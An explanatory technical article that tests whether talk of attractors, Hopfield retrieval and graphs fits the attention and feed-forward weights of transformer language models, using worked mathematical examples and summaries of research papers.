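# Attractors and graphs in transformers: what the attention and feed-forward weights do and do not form

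## What would it mean for a transformer to have attractors or to be a graph?

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, and most large language models are transformers. It splits a text into tokens (words or fragments of words), assigns each token a vector, and updates the vectors layer by layer. After the final layer, it uses the last token's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the layers' weights, which then stay the same for every text.

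Researchers have borrowed terms from dynamical systems theory and from graphs to describe these updates. Dynamical systems theory studies what happens to a state when a rule acts on it repeatedly. In this description, token vectors move towards attractors, roughly as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl, or a layer retrieves a stored pattern from an associative memory. In the graph description, tokens, words or neurons are nodes, and numbers in the model are the links between them. Either description can be exact or a loose analogy, depending on what counts as the state, as a step and as a node. Those choices only make sense in terms of the model's equations.

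### One transformer block

A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward layer, which transforms each token's vector separately. Write $x_i$ for the vector of token $i$, a list of $d$ numbers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the vectors that run through the model the residual stream, and stress that each layer adds its output to the stream rather than overwriting it.

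An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Two matrices describe a head. The query-key matrix $W_{QK}=W_Q^\top W_K$ scores how strongly one token attends to another, and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}=W_O W_V$ sets what the head copies from an attended token. The score of token $j$ for token $i$ is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{N(x_i)^\top\, W_{QK}\, N(x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

Here $N$ is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The number $d_h$ is the length of the head's query and key vectors. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

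$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}}\ \text{ for } j\le i,\qquad A_{ij}=0\ \text{ for } j>i.$$

The zeros for $j>i$ are the causal mask, which prevents any token from receiving information from a later one. Every row of $A$ sums to 1. Suppose the third token of a text has scores 0, 0 and 0.69 for tokens 1, 2 and 3. The exponentials are 1, 1 and about 2, so the weights are about 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is always 1.

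The block then adds the output of all heads $h$ to the stream, and after that the output of the feed-forward layer:

$$y_i=x_i+\sum_h\sum_{j\le i}A^h_{ij}\,W^h_{OV}\,N(x_j),\qquad x_i'=y_i+W_{\text{out}}\,\phi\big(W_{\text{in}}N(y_i)\big).$$

The function $\phi$ bends each entry separately, for instance by pushing negative numbers towards zero. The entries that come out of $\phi$ are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions. (The equations leave out constant bias terms and the signal that encodes each token's position.)

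If we freeze the weights $A$ at the values they take on some text, the attention layer becomes a linear function of the token vectors, apart from normalisation. Elhage and colleagues use this simplification throughout. The feed-forward layer can't be made linear in this way because of the nonlinearity $\phi$.

Models differ in where they normalise, and this affects their dynamics. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, write the block with four optional normalisation slots, one before and one after each of the two additions. The equations above normalise only the copy that enters a layer, so the stream itself can grow without limit. A norm after the addition keeps the stream bounded.

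### Fixed points, attractors and their relatives

A dynamical system is a set of states and a rule $f$ that gives the next state, $x_{t+1}=f(x_t)$. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, $f(x)=x$. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (2018) gives the usual definition of the simplest attractor, a fixed point to which all sufficiently close trajectories converge. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that converge to it. An attractor can also be a set of several states, such as a limit cycle, which is a closed loop that the system repeats.

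A one-dimensional example has most of these features. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, uses the curve $E(u)=(u^2-1)^2/4$, which has two valleys, at $u=-1$ and $u=1$, and a hump between them at 0. Walking downhill with step size $\eta$ gives the map

$$f(u)=u+\eta\,(u-u^3).$$

With $\eta=0.5$, a start at 0.5 moves to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and on towards 1, and a start at −0.5 moves towards −1 in the same way. The fixed points are −1, 0 and 1, and the outer two are attractors. Between about −1.73 and 1.73, negative starts are in the basin of −1 and positive starts are in the basin of 1. A system placed exactly at 0 stays there, but the slightest push sends it away, so 0 is a repeller.

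The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of $f$, and it shows whether small disturbances grow or shrink. In one dimension it is the slope, here $1+\eta-3\eta u^2$. The slope is 0 at $u=\pm1$ and 1.5 at $u=0$, where a small disturbance therefore grows by half with each step. In general, a fixed point attracts if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian is smaller than 1 in absolute value. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* omits the necessary words "in absolute value" when it states this test. With a step size of 1.05, the slope at $u=1$ is −1.1, which is less than 1, but the point no longer attracts because each step overshoots it by more than the last. Farid shows that the system then settles into jumping between two values forever, a limit cycle of period two.

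A saddle is a fixed point that attracts in some directions and repels in others, so it needs at least two dimensions. For example, the map that sends $(a,b)$ to $(0.5a,\,2b)$ has a saddle at the origin. Starting points with $b=0$ approach the origin, and all others eventually move away from it, though those with $b$ very close to 0 may stay nearby for a long time first.

A contraction reduces the distance between any two states to at most $c$ times its previous value, for some fixed $c<1$. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a contraction on a space such as $\mathbb{R}^d$ has exactly one fixed point, and that applying the contraction repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. Being a contraction is therefore a stronger condition than having an attractor. A memory that stores several patterns as attractors needs several basins, so its update cannot be a contraction on the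 whole space. The double-well map is not a contraction either.

An energy function assigns each state a number that never rises as the system runs. In the example, $E$ is itself an energy function at $\eta=0.5$. Starting from the state 0.5, it falls from 0.141 to 0.070, 0.015 and 0.001. If the energy falls strictly everywhere except at fixed points, limit cycles are impossible, because the energy would have to rise for the system to return to an earlier state. But *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) points out that tokens can gather in clusters without any energy function. It also finds simplified attention models, with one fixed set of weights, whose motion is recurrent and complex.

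### Three things that can play the part of time

These definitions all assume that the system is autonomous, meaning that the same rule $f$ acts at every step. In a language model, the steps can come from any of three processes, and the assumption fails for the one most papers refer to.

**Depth.** The state is the whole set of token vectors, and each step applies one block, $x^{(\ell+1)}=F_\ell(x^{(\ell)})$. The difficulty is that each block has its own weights, so block 4 may change a state that block 3 leaves unchanged. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, use smaller steps. They record the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 blocks, before each attention layer and each feed-forward layer, and treat the 64 recordings as moments in time. Successive steps then alternate between two different kinds of operation. They acknowledge that transformers lack the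 inherent temporal dynamics of a recurrent network.

We can put depth in autonomous form by making the layer number part of the state, so that a single rule sends $(x,\ell)$ to $(F_\ell(x),\ell+1)$. This rule has no fixed points because the second entry always grows. Some definitions of an attractor allow the rule to change with time. They describe a moving set that trajectories approach when they start ever further back in the past, but in a model with 32 blocks a trajectory can start at most 32 steps back. Farid gives a range of 6 to about 100 layers and concludes that finite-time versions must replace notions such as "attractor".

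The eigenvalue test fails across depth as well. Consider two layers with the Jacobians

$$J_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have only the eigenvalue 0, and applying either one twice would reduce any disturbance to zero. But applying one after the other sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,2)$ and then to $(4,0)$, which quadruples the disturbance. The effect across depth depends on the product of the Jacobians, and one cannot infer how that product behaves from the eigenvalues of its factors.

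**Repeated passes through the same layers.** A looped transformer sends its state through one stack of blocks several times. If $S$ is the effect of the whole stack, a fixed point is a state $X$ that satisfies $X=S(X)$, which is the textbook definition. Many looped models also feed the original input in again at each pass, which is known as input injection. The rule then depends on the input but stays the same at every pass, so for each input the system is still autonomous in the sense used here.

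Papers differ on what "autonomous" means. *NAIS-Net* (2018) describes a network with shared weights and repeated input as "time-invariant" but "non-autonomous", because the input drives it externally. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) also reserves "autonomous" for loops without input injection. It proves that, under mild assumptions, the fixed points of these loops are isolated from one another for almost all settings of the weights. The input can then only select one of the basins that the weights have already fixed.

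**Text fed back as input.** A program can feed a model's output back to it. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. If $T_n$ is the text after $n$ rounds and $P$ is the paraphrasing step, then $T_{n+1}=P(T_n)$. The texts tended to alternate between two groups of similar wordings, which is a limit cycle of period two or something near it. Ordinary text generation also applies one rule at every step, but the model usually draws the next token at random, which makes the system stochastic. Each token also lengthens the context, so the full state never recurs. Farid notes that when a model repeats a phrase endlessly, the loop exists only in the most recent tokens.

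Training is also an iterated process, and Farid counts it as one of three "clocks", along with depth and generation. However, its state is the weights rather than the vectors or the text.

### Trajectories that merge without a fixed point

It is tempting to take convergence across depth as a sign of an attractor. A one-line system shows why that does not follow. Let layer $\ell$ apply the update

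$$x(\ell+1)=0.5\,x(\ell)+\ell,$$

and run it from the starts 0 and 8.

| Layer $\ell$ | From 0 | From 8 | Gap | Fixed point of this layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 4.75 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 5 | 6.125 | 6.375 | 0.25 | 10 |

The gap between the two trajectories halves at each layer, and soon nobody could tell from the state where the system began. Both values keep moving, though, because the fixed point changes with each layer. Each layer alone is a contraction with its fixed point at $2\ell$, and both trajectories approach the line $2\ell-4$, which is always four units below the current layer's fixed point. If layer 3 were applied repeatedly instead, the update would be $0.5x+3$ at every step, and both trajectories would settle at 6.

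If the vectors for two prompts become more alike with depth, that is evidence that the layers shrink differences between them. To claim an attractor, a researcher would have to identify the rule that repeats, show a state or cycle that the rule preserves, and show that nearby disturbed states return to it. If the claim is also that training formed the attractor, the same test must give a different result on a model with random weights.

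### Graphs, and why every matrix is one

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges that join pairs of them. In a directed graph each edge has a start and an end, and in a weighted graph it carries a number. The adjacency matrix lists these numbers: the entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the weight of the edge from node $i$ to node $j$. The attention weights in the earlier example fit the definition directly, with edges of weight 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 from the third token to tokens 1, 2 and 3. (The edge points at the attended token, and the information flows the other way.)

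For an undirected graph, the Laplacian $L=D-A$ is the diagonal matrix $D$ of node degrees, the sum of each node's edge weights, minus the adjacency matrix. Take three nodes in a row, with edges 1–2 and 2–3:

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3. The eigenvalue 0 occurs only once, with eigenvector $(1,1,1)$, because the graph is connected. The eigenvector for 1 is $(1,0,-1)$, and using its entries as positions places the nodes on a line in the right order. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues give neighbouring nodes similar values, so they describe the large-scale shape of a graph. Directed graphs have several versions of the Laplacian. If each node's degree is the total weight of its outgoing edges, the attention graph has the Laplacian $I-A$, since every row of $A$ sums to 1.

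Any square matrix is the adjacency matrix of some weighted directed graph, and any rectangular matrix links a set of row nodes to a set of column nodes. A transformer consists largely of matrices, so calling it a graph is true but nearly uninformative until someone specifies what the nodes are and what the edges predict. Four sets of nodes appear in the literature.

**The tokens of one input** can be treated as the nodes of a graph whose edges are attention weights, with a new graph for every text, layer and head. Attention then has the form of message passing, in which each node updates its vector with a weighted sum of vectors from its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues note that one could treat each attention pattern as a set of weights on a graph and the layer as a sum of graph convolutions, though they find the need for several graphs at once inelegant. This form comes with the architecture,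 so it is not evidence about what a model has learned. A substantive claim would be that the edges follow some relation in the text, such as grammar or a network that the prompt describes, and that cutting an edge changes the output accordingly. A large attention weight does not establish that an edge affects the output, because $W_{OV}$ may map the attended vector to nearly zero.

If the nodes are **vocabulary items or entities**, the graph sits in the weights and is the same for every input. For a model with a single attention layer, Elhage and colleagues multiply each head's matrices by those that convert tokens to vectors and back. This gives two tables per head, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, or some 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Such tables exist even for random weights. To support the claim that a model stores a graph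 of cities or family relations, large entries have to match links in the training data, and the model has to use those entries when it answers. If the model has also formed the overall shape of the graph, distances between embeddings should reflect paths of several steps that no training example spelled out.

The nodes can be **neurons**, with connection weights or correlations between activations as edges. If the nodes are coordinates of the residual stream, the graph depends on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the stream, and every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour, but this rotation can change the graph. For example, the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$ has no edge between its two units, but rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns it into $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$, which only has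 edges between them. Feed-forward neurons don't have this problem, because $\phi$ acts on each one separately and so singles out their axes.

With either choice, the graph should predict something that the matrix was not chosen to display, and predict it better than a graph from an untrained copy of the model. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) runs that control on OLMo 3 7B, a language model with saved checkpoints from before and during training. Some of the group structure in the paper's graphs is already informative before training.

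In a graph of training examples, an edge would record how much training on one example changes the model's behaviour on another, or how similar the model's vectors for the two are. A researcher builds this graph afterwards from a chosen measure, and a different measure gives different edges. The model does not compute the graph during a forward pass. The decisive test is to remove an example, retrain the model, and check whether its behaviour changes on the examples linked to the removed one, which takes a lot of compute.

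## Is attention a step of retrieval in a Hopfield network?

The best-known argument for attractors in transformers rests on an exact equality between one step of softmax attention and one retrieval step in a particular associative memory. The equality holds if the attention head copies the same vectors that it compares with the query. An associative memory stores patterns as attractors, so a damaged copy of a pattern moves towards the intact one. The equality does not show that a transformer ever reaches such an attractor, because the memory repeats its step until it settles and an ordinary transformer does not.

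### Hopfield's energy

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a memory made of $n$ units $\sigma_i$, each either +1 or −1, with a connection weight $J_{ij}$ between every pair. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, sets out the model in modern notation. Without its optional thresholds, the energy and the update rule are

$$E(\sigma)=-\tfrac12\sum_{i\ne j}J_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j,\qquad \sigma_i\leftarrow\operatorname{sign}(h_i),\quad h_i=\sum_{j\ne i}J_{ij}\,\sigma_j.$$

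The units update one at a time. A unit flips only when its sign disagrees with $h_i$, and each flip lowers the energy by $2|h_i|$. Since there are finitely many states, the network eventually reaches one where no unit flips.

This proof requires symmetric weights, $J_{ij}=J_{ji}$, and units that update one at a time. Take two units with $J_{12}=J_{21}=1$, starting at $(1,-1)$. If both update at once, they swap signs forever. If the first unit updates first, it changes to $-1$ and the network stays at $(-1,-1)$.

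To store $K$ patterns $u^1,\dots,u^K$, the Hebbian rule strengthens the connection between units that agree:

$$J_{ij}=\frac1n\sum_{\mu=1}^K u^\mu_i u^\mu_j,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad E=-\frac n2\sum_{\mu=1}^K m_\mu^2+\text{const},\quad m_\mu=\frac1n\sum_i u^\mu_i\sigma_i.$$

The overlap $m_\mu$ is 1 when the state equals pattern $\mu$ and close to 0 for an unrelated state, so the energy is low near the patterns. In a simulation by Dehghani with 18 random patterns and 400 units, a pattern with 28% of its entries flipped started at an overlap of 0.44 and recovered completely. The rule also creates attractors that are not stored patterns, such as the majority vote of three patterns. Retrieval of random patterns breaks down when about $0.138n$ are stored, a limit that physicists derived some years after Hopfield's paper.

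### From squared overlaps to softmax

The limit is low because small overlaps with all the other patterns add up and drown out the right one. A function steeper than the square makes large overlaps count for more. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, recount how earlier researchers replaced the square with a higher power $k$, which raised the capacity to the order of $n^{k-1}$, and then with an exponential, which raised it to about $2^{n/2}$. Those networks still had binary states. Ramsauer and colleagues extended the exponential version to states that can be any vector $z$, with the energy

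$$E(z)=-\frac1\beta\log\sum_{\mu=1}^K e^{\beta u_\mu^\top z}+\frac12 z^\top z+\text{const}.$$

The first term rewards agreement with at least one stored pattern $u_\mu$, and the second keeps the state from growing without limit. The number $\beta$ sets how sharply the memory distinguishes between patterns. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla E(z)=z-\sum_{\mu}p_\mu u_\mu,\qquad p_\mu=\frac{e^{\beta u_\mu^\top z}}{\sum_\nu e^{\beta u_\nu^\top z}},$$

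and a step of size 1 down this slope cancels the old state completely:

$$z_{\text{new}}=z-\nabla E(z)=\sum_\mu p_\mu u_\mu.$$

The new state is a softmax-weighted average of the stored patterns.

The update can't overshoot, unlike the fixed-size steps in the double-well example. The logarithmic term of $E$, with its minus sign, is concave, so it never rises above its tangent plane at the current state $z_t$. Replacing the term with that plane gives $\frac12\|z-\sum_\mu p_\mu u_\mu\|^2$ plus a constant. This function is never below $E$, equals $E$ at $z_t$, and has its minimum at $\sum_\mu p_\mu u_\mu$, which is the updated state. Each update therefore lowers the energy by at least half the squared length of the step, which rules out limit cycles. Ramsauer and colleagues use this construction, called the concave-convex procedure, to prove convergence.

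To get attention, let the state $z$ be the query $W_QN(x_i)$ and the stored patterns $u_j$ be the keys $W_KN(x_j)$ of the tokens that token $i$ can attend to, and set $\beta=1/\sqrt{d_h}$. Then $\beta u_j^\top z$ is the attention score $s_{ij}$, $p_j$ is the attention weight $A_{ij}$, and the retrieval step returns $\sum_jA_{ij}W_KN(x_j)$. A head whose values equal its keys computes this same sum before applying its output matrix.

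### Two patterns worked through

Store the patterns $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and start from the query $(0.8,\,0.6)$, which is slightly closer to the first. The products of the state with the patterns are just its two coordinates, so each step replaces the state with the softmax of $\beta$ times itself. If $\delta$ is the difference between the coordinates, then

$$\delta_{\text{new}}=\frac{e^{\beta z_1}-e^{\beta z_2}}{e^{\beta z_1}+e^{\beta z_2}}=\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\beta\delta}{2}\Big),$$

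and after the first step the coordinates always sum to 1.

| Step | State at $\beta=1$ | State at $\beta=8$ | Energy at $\beta=8$, without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | −0.323 |
| 1 | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.83, 0.17) | −0.472 |
| 2 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.995, 0.005) | −0.500 |
| Limit | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9997, 0.0003) | −0.500 |

At $\beta=1$ retrieval ends at the average of the patterns, whichever one the query resembled, while at $\beta=8$ it ends at or near the first pattern. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) points out that with softmax the attractors only approach the stored patterns as $\beta$ grows, and constructs related networks that retrieve them exactly.

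The change comes at $\beta=2$ because the slope of $\tanh(\beta\delta/2)$ at $\delta=0$ is $\beta/2$, so a small difference shrinks when $\beta$ is below 2 and grows when it is above 2. Above 2, the average $(0.5,0.5)$ is a saddle that only states with equal coordinates reach. Alswaidan and Varner (2026), in *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy*, state that for any set of patterns, the energy has a single minimum as long as $\beta$ times the square of the pattern matrix's largest singular value is below 2. Here that singular value is 1, so the condition is $\beta<2$.

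In a transformer, the size of the head fixes $\beta$, but training can lengthen the keys and so move a head from averaging patterns to selecting one. For two perpendicular patterns of length $r$, this change comes at $\beta r^2=2$. With $d_h=64$, $\beta$ is 1/8, so the patterns separate once $r$ exceeds 4.

### Three kinds of fixed point

With more than two patterns, a memory can also settle on the average of some of them. Take $(1,\,0.1)$, $(1,\,-0.1)$ and $(-1,\,0)$, the first two of which are similar. At $\beta=0.1$, every starting point converges to about $(0.37,\,0)$, close to the mean of all three. At $\beta=8$, there are two attractors, one halfway between the similar patterns and one next to the third. The similar patterns have separate attractors only when $\beta$ is above about 100. Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish between a global average, an average over a subset, and a fixed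 point near a single pattern. They call the subset average a "metastable state", although it is a true attractor, not a cluster that eventually dissolves.

The paper also proves two theorems that made the network attractive for deep learning. The number of random patterns it can store grows exponentially with the dimension, and a single update brings a query exponentially close to a well-separated pattern. In the two settings for which the paper works out constants, the storage formula guarantees only about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and 11 in 75, so the guaranteed number becomes large only in higher dimensions. The one-step theorem requires the query to start near its pattern, and its error bound can be loose. For the query $(0.8,0.6)$ at $\beta=8$, the bound is about 17, while the actual error after one step is 0.24.

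Ramsauer and colleagues then applied the three cases to BERT, a 2018 Google language model that reads text in both directions. For each head, they counted the tokens in the smallest group whose attention weights total 0.9, and took the median over many texts. In the lower layers, many heads spread their attention over more than half of the tokens. In the middle layers, many heads had groups of an eighth to a half of the tokens, and many others had groups of at most 1/32 (16 out of 512). Sizes between these two ranges were most common in the last layers. While training a smaller BERT, they saw heads in the middle layers switch to the smallest groups after about 9,000 to 10,000 updates, as the training loss dropped sharply. They proposed replacing the heads with the broadest attention with a fixed bell-shaped average over positions, which needs far fewer parameters.

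The counts usefully describe how widely BERT's heads spread their attention, but they don't establish which fixed point a head would reach, because the heads take only one step. In the two-pattern example at $\beta=8$, the first step has weights 0.83 and 0.17. Both weights are needed to reach a total of 0.9, so the count is two, which suggests an average over both patterns, but the attractor is a single pattern.

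### Where the identity stops

*Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* states that attention matches a step of Hopfield retrieval for a single head whose projection matrices are identities. The derivation does not support Alswaidan and Varner's broader claim that every attention head implicitly minimises the Hopfield energy. A trained head has its own value matrix, so it can give different values to two tokens with the same key. In the version by Ramsauer and colleagues, those tokens must have the same value because the value is a linear function of the key. In a transformer, the output matrix then transforms the head's result, and the model adds it to the residual stream. A Hopfield step would instead replace the old state with its result, which could serve as the next query to the same memory.

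Repeating the step raises another difficulty. The convergence proof treats the stored patterns as constants, but in self-attention the keys come from the same tokens that the layer updates. D'Amico and Negri (2024) write in *Self-attention as an attractor network* that cross-attention, in which the keys come from a separate sequence, can be written as a modern Hopfield network, but self-attention cannot. On their poster for the paper, they reduce the transformer to a self-attention update that they iterate without feed-forward layers. In the paper's subtitle they call the resulting memories "transient", which is weaker than the permanent attractors of a Hopfield network.

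An ordinary transformer doesn't repeat the same update in any case, because each block has its own weights and therefore its own attention energy. A step that lowers one block's energy may raise the next block's. In the example at $\beta=1$, one step only gets from $(0.8,0.6)$ to $(0.55,0.45)$, and the next block may not continue towards $(0.5,0.5)$.

With a causal mask, the identity still holds for a single token, since the mask only limits the memory to that token and the earlier ones. But the layer's update of the whole sequence can't be plain gradient descent on a single energy function of all the token vectors. If it were, the influence of token 3 on token 5 would have to match the influence of token 5 on token 3, because mixed second derivatives are equal, and the mask sets the influence of token 5 on token 3 to zero. Some other quantity might still decrease at every step.

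Layer normalisation also changes the lengths of vectors, and therefore the effective $\beta$. The feed-forward layers, which some researchers interpret as memories too, add another update that the attention energy does not include. Hopfield also required symmetric weights, but a transformer's query-key matrix need not be symmetric, so any symmetry would have to come from training.

### Models built to descend an energy

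One can instead start from an energy and derive the layers. Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, replace the stack of blocks with one block that they apply repeatedly. Write $g_i$ for the normalised vector of token $i$. Their attention energy, for one head, is

$$E_{\text{att}}=-\frac1\beta\sum_i\log\sum_{j\ne i}\exp\!\big(\beta\,g_i^\top W_{QK}\,g_j\big).$$

It resembles the Hopfield energy, but the keys now move along with the queries. Its downhill direction for token $i$ has two parts:

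$$-\frac{\partial E_{\text{att}}}{\partial g_i}=\sum_{j\ne i}A_{ij}\,W_{QK}\,g_j+\sum_{j\ne i}A_{ji}\,W_{QK}^\top\,g_j.$$

The first sum is ordinary attention with the output-value matrix set equal to the query-key matrix. The second, which has no counterpart in a standard transformer, moves each token in response to the tokens that attend to it. Without it, the energy could rise. The feed-forward weights are tied too, with the output matrix equal to the transpose of the input matrix. The feed-forward part runs in parallel with attention, so the block descends the sum of their energies. Layer normalisation preserves the descent because its matrix of derivatives is symmetric and never reverses the downhill direction.

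With these constraints, the energy falls until the tokens reach a fixed point. The proof covers continuous time, but a computer takes finite steps, which could overshoot if they were too large. Hoover and colleagues trained the model to complete ImageNet photographs with half of their patches hidden, and after 12 steps it filled in details such as the texture of a dog's fur. They also report strong results at finding anomalous nodes in graphs and classifying graphs. None of these tasks involves predicting the next word.

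*Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (Xu, Couturier and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. It gives each token its own energy and holds the layer's input vectors fixed while that token's state moves. The causal mask then causes no problem, and the second sum disappears. One gradient step gives standard attention, again with $W_{OV}=W_{QK}$, and this tying halves the number of attention parameters. A similar construction for the feed-forward layer ties its input and output weights and cuts its parameters by a third.

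They compared these layers with those of Llama-style models of 86 to 162 million parameters, trained on the same number of tokens. They measured perplexity on unseen text, where lower values mean better prediction.

| Layers replaced | Steps per layer | Perplexity against the Llama baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1 | Little changed |
| Attention | 2 | Better in some variants |
| Feed-forward | 1 | Worse |
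| Feed-forward | 2 | Worse, by a smaller margin |
| Both | 2 | Comparable |

The second step helped consistently, but running an ordinary attention layer twice did not help and sometimes made results worse. Using more than two steps did not consistently improve language models further, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training through repeated updates. The second step also requires extra computation, and they did not optimise for speed or test the models on practical tasks.

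These language models are still not attractor networks, because each layer has its own weights and takes at most two steps. The attention energy also lacks the quadratic term of the Hopfield energy, so it has no minimum, and a state that kept descending it would grow without limit. The experiments show that, at this small scale, a language model can do without a separate output-value matrix with little loss in performance. But the Llama baselines could learn any output-value matrix, and Xu and colleagues do not report how close the learned matrix came to the query-key matrix.

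## Do the attention weights measure similarity between tokens?

Attention weights only partly measure similarity between tokens. A token can attend strongly to tokens unlike itself, and to tokens that would attend only weakly to it. A Hopfield memory needs symmetric weights for its energy to fall. Training makes query-key matrices more symmetric in models that read text in both directions, but much less so in models that predict the next token, as most large language models do.

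### A mutual part and a directed part

Write $M$ for the query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ of one head. Leaving out normalisation, position and the constant factor, the score of token $j$ for token $i$ is $x_i^\top M x_j$. A function like this, linear in each of its two vectors, is a bilinear form. Any square matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric and a skew-symmetric part:

$$M=M_s+M_a,\qquad M_s=\tfrac12(M+M^\top),\qquad M_a=\tfrac12(M-M^\top).$$

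Swapping the two tokens leaves the contribution of $M_s$ unchanged and reverses the sign of the contribution of $M_a$. The symmetric part therefore gives an undirected relation between tokens, and the skew part adds direction. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If token A has vector $(1,0)$ and token B has vector $(0,1)$, the score of B for A is 2 and the score of A for B is 0. The symmetric part contributes 1 to both scores, and the skew part adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second.

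A symmetric relation need not be a similarity. With the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$, the score between A and B is 1, but the score between A and itself is 0, and the score between the vector $(1,-1)$ and itself is −2. In the strict sense, a similarity is the dot product of two vectors after applying the same transformation $B$ to both, so $M=B^\top B$. This requires $M$ to be symmetric and positive semidefinite, meaning that $x^\top Mx$ is never negative. The symmetric part in the first example meets this requirement, since its eigenvalues are 2 and 0.

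The symmetric parts of trained heads fail it. A token's score for itself is the dot product of its query and its key, which we can rewrite as

$$(W_Qx)^\top(W_Kx)=\tfrac14\|W_Qx+W_Kx\|^2-\tfrac14\|W_Qx-W_Kx\|^2.$$

The first term can only raise the score, and the second can only lower it. In *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, O'Desky (2026) proves that $M_s$ has exactly $d_h$ positive and $d_h$ negative eigenvalues for almost all query and key weights, as long as the head size $d_h$ is at most half the dimension of the residual stream. All 9,512 heads he inspected, from fourteen language models, have this property. One exception is the symmetric attention that *NoiseFormer* (2026) describes, where the query and key weights are equal, so the second term vanishes and $M$ is positive semidefinite.

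The theorem fixes the number of negative eigenvalues but not their size. In GPT-2, O'Desky finds that the typical positive eigenvalue is much larger in magnitude than the typical negative one in some heads, much smaller in others, and about the same in others. Heads with much larger positive eigenvalues have a symmetric part that is close to a similarity.

Even a perfect similarity score does not produce symmetric attention weights, because the softmax normalises each token's scores separately. Suppose two tokens have the one-dimensional vectors 2 and 1, with $M=1$ and no causal mask. The score between them is 2 in both directions. The first token's score with itself is 4, so it gives the second a weight of 0.12. The second token's score with itself is only 1, so it gives the first a weight of 0.73. The second token therefore attends more to the first, whose vector is longer, than to itself.

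### How the training task shapes the matrix

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, measure how symmetric these matrices are. Their score compares the two parts by the sum of their squared entries, written $\|\cdot\|^2$:

$$s=\frac{\|M_s\|^2-\|M_a\|^2}{\|M\|^2}.$$

The score is 1 for a symmetric matrix, −1 for a skew-symmetric one and near 0 for a large random one. The example has $s=(4-2)/6=1/3$. (The paper's formula has an extra factor of 2, which would give 2/3 here and 2 for any symmetric matrix, although the paper states a range of −1 to 1.) A score of 0 means the symmetric and skew-symmetric parts are equally large, not that the symmetric part is missing.

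Their explanation starts from the gradient. When token $j$ helps to predict token $i$, training changes $M$ by a multiple of the matrix $x_ix_j^\top$, so the total change is

$$\Delta M\propto\sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}\,x_ix_j^\top,$$

where $\beta_{ij}$ depends on how token $j$ contributed to the error in predicting token $i$. If $x_i=(1,0)$ and $x_j=(0,1)$, the matrix $x_ix_j^\top$ has a single 1 in its upper right corner, which changes the score of $j$ for $i$ but not the reverse. Bidirectional training, in which a model fills in hidden words from the text on both sides, also uses token $i$ to predict token $j$. This adds a multiple of the transposed matrix, and if $\beta_{ij}$ and $\beta_{ji}$ are similar, the sum is nearly symmetric. Next-token training uses only earlier tokens to predict later ones, so the transposed term is missing. The one-way matrix in this example has a symmetry score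 of 0, which suggests why such training need not drive the score towards −1.

The argument drops the softmax and assumes, without proving it, that $\beta_{ij}$ and $\beta_{ji}$ have the same sign and similar size. It also treats $M$ as if training updated it directly, when training actually updates the query and key weights. Bidirectional training hides only 15–30% of the tokens in a text, and the pairing works only when both tokens are hidden. Saponati and colleagues estimate that this applies to about 25% of the updates.

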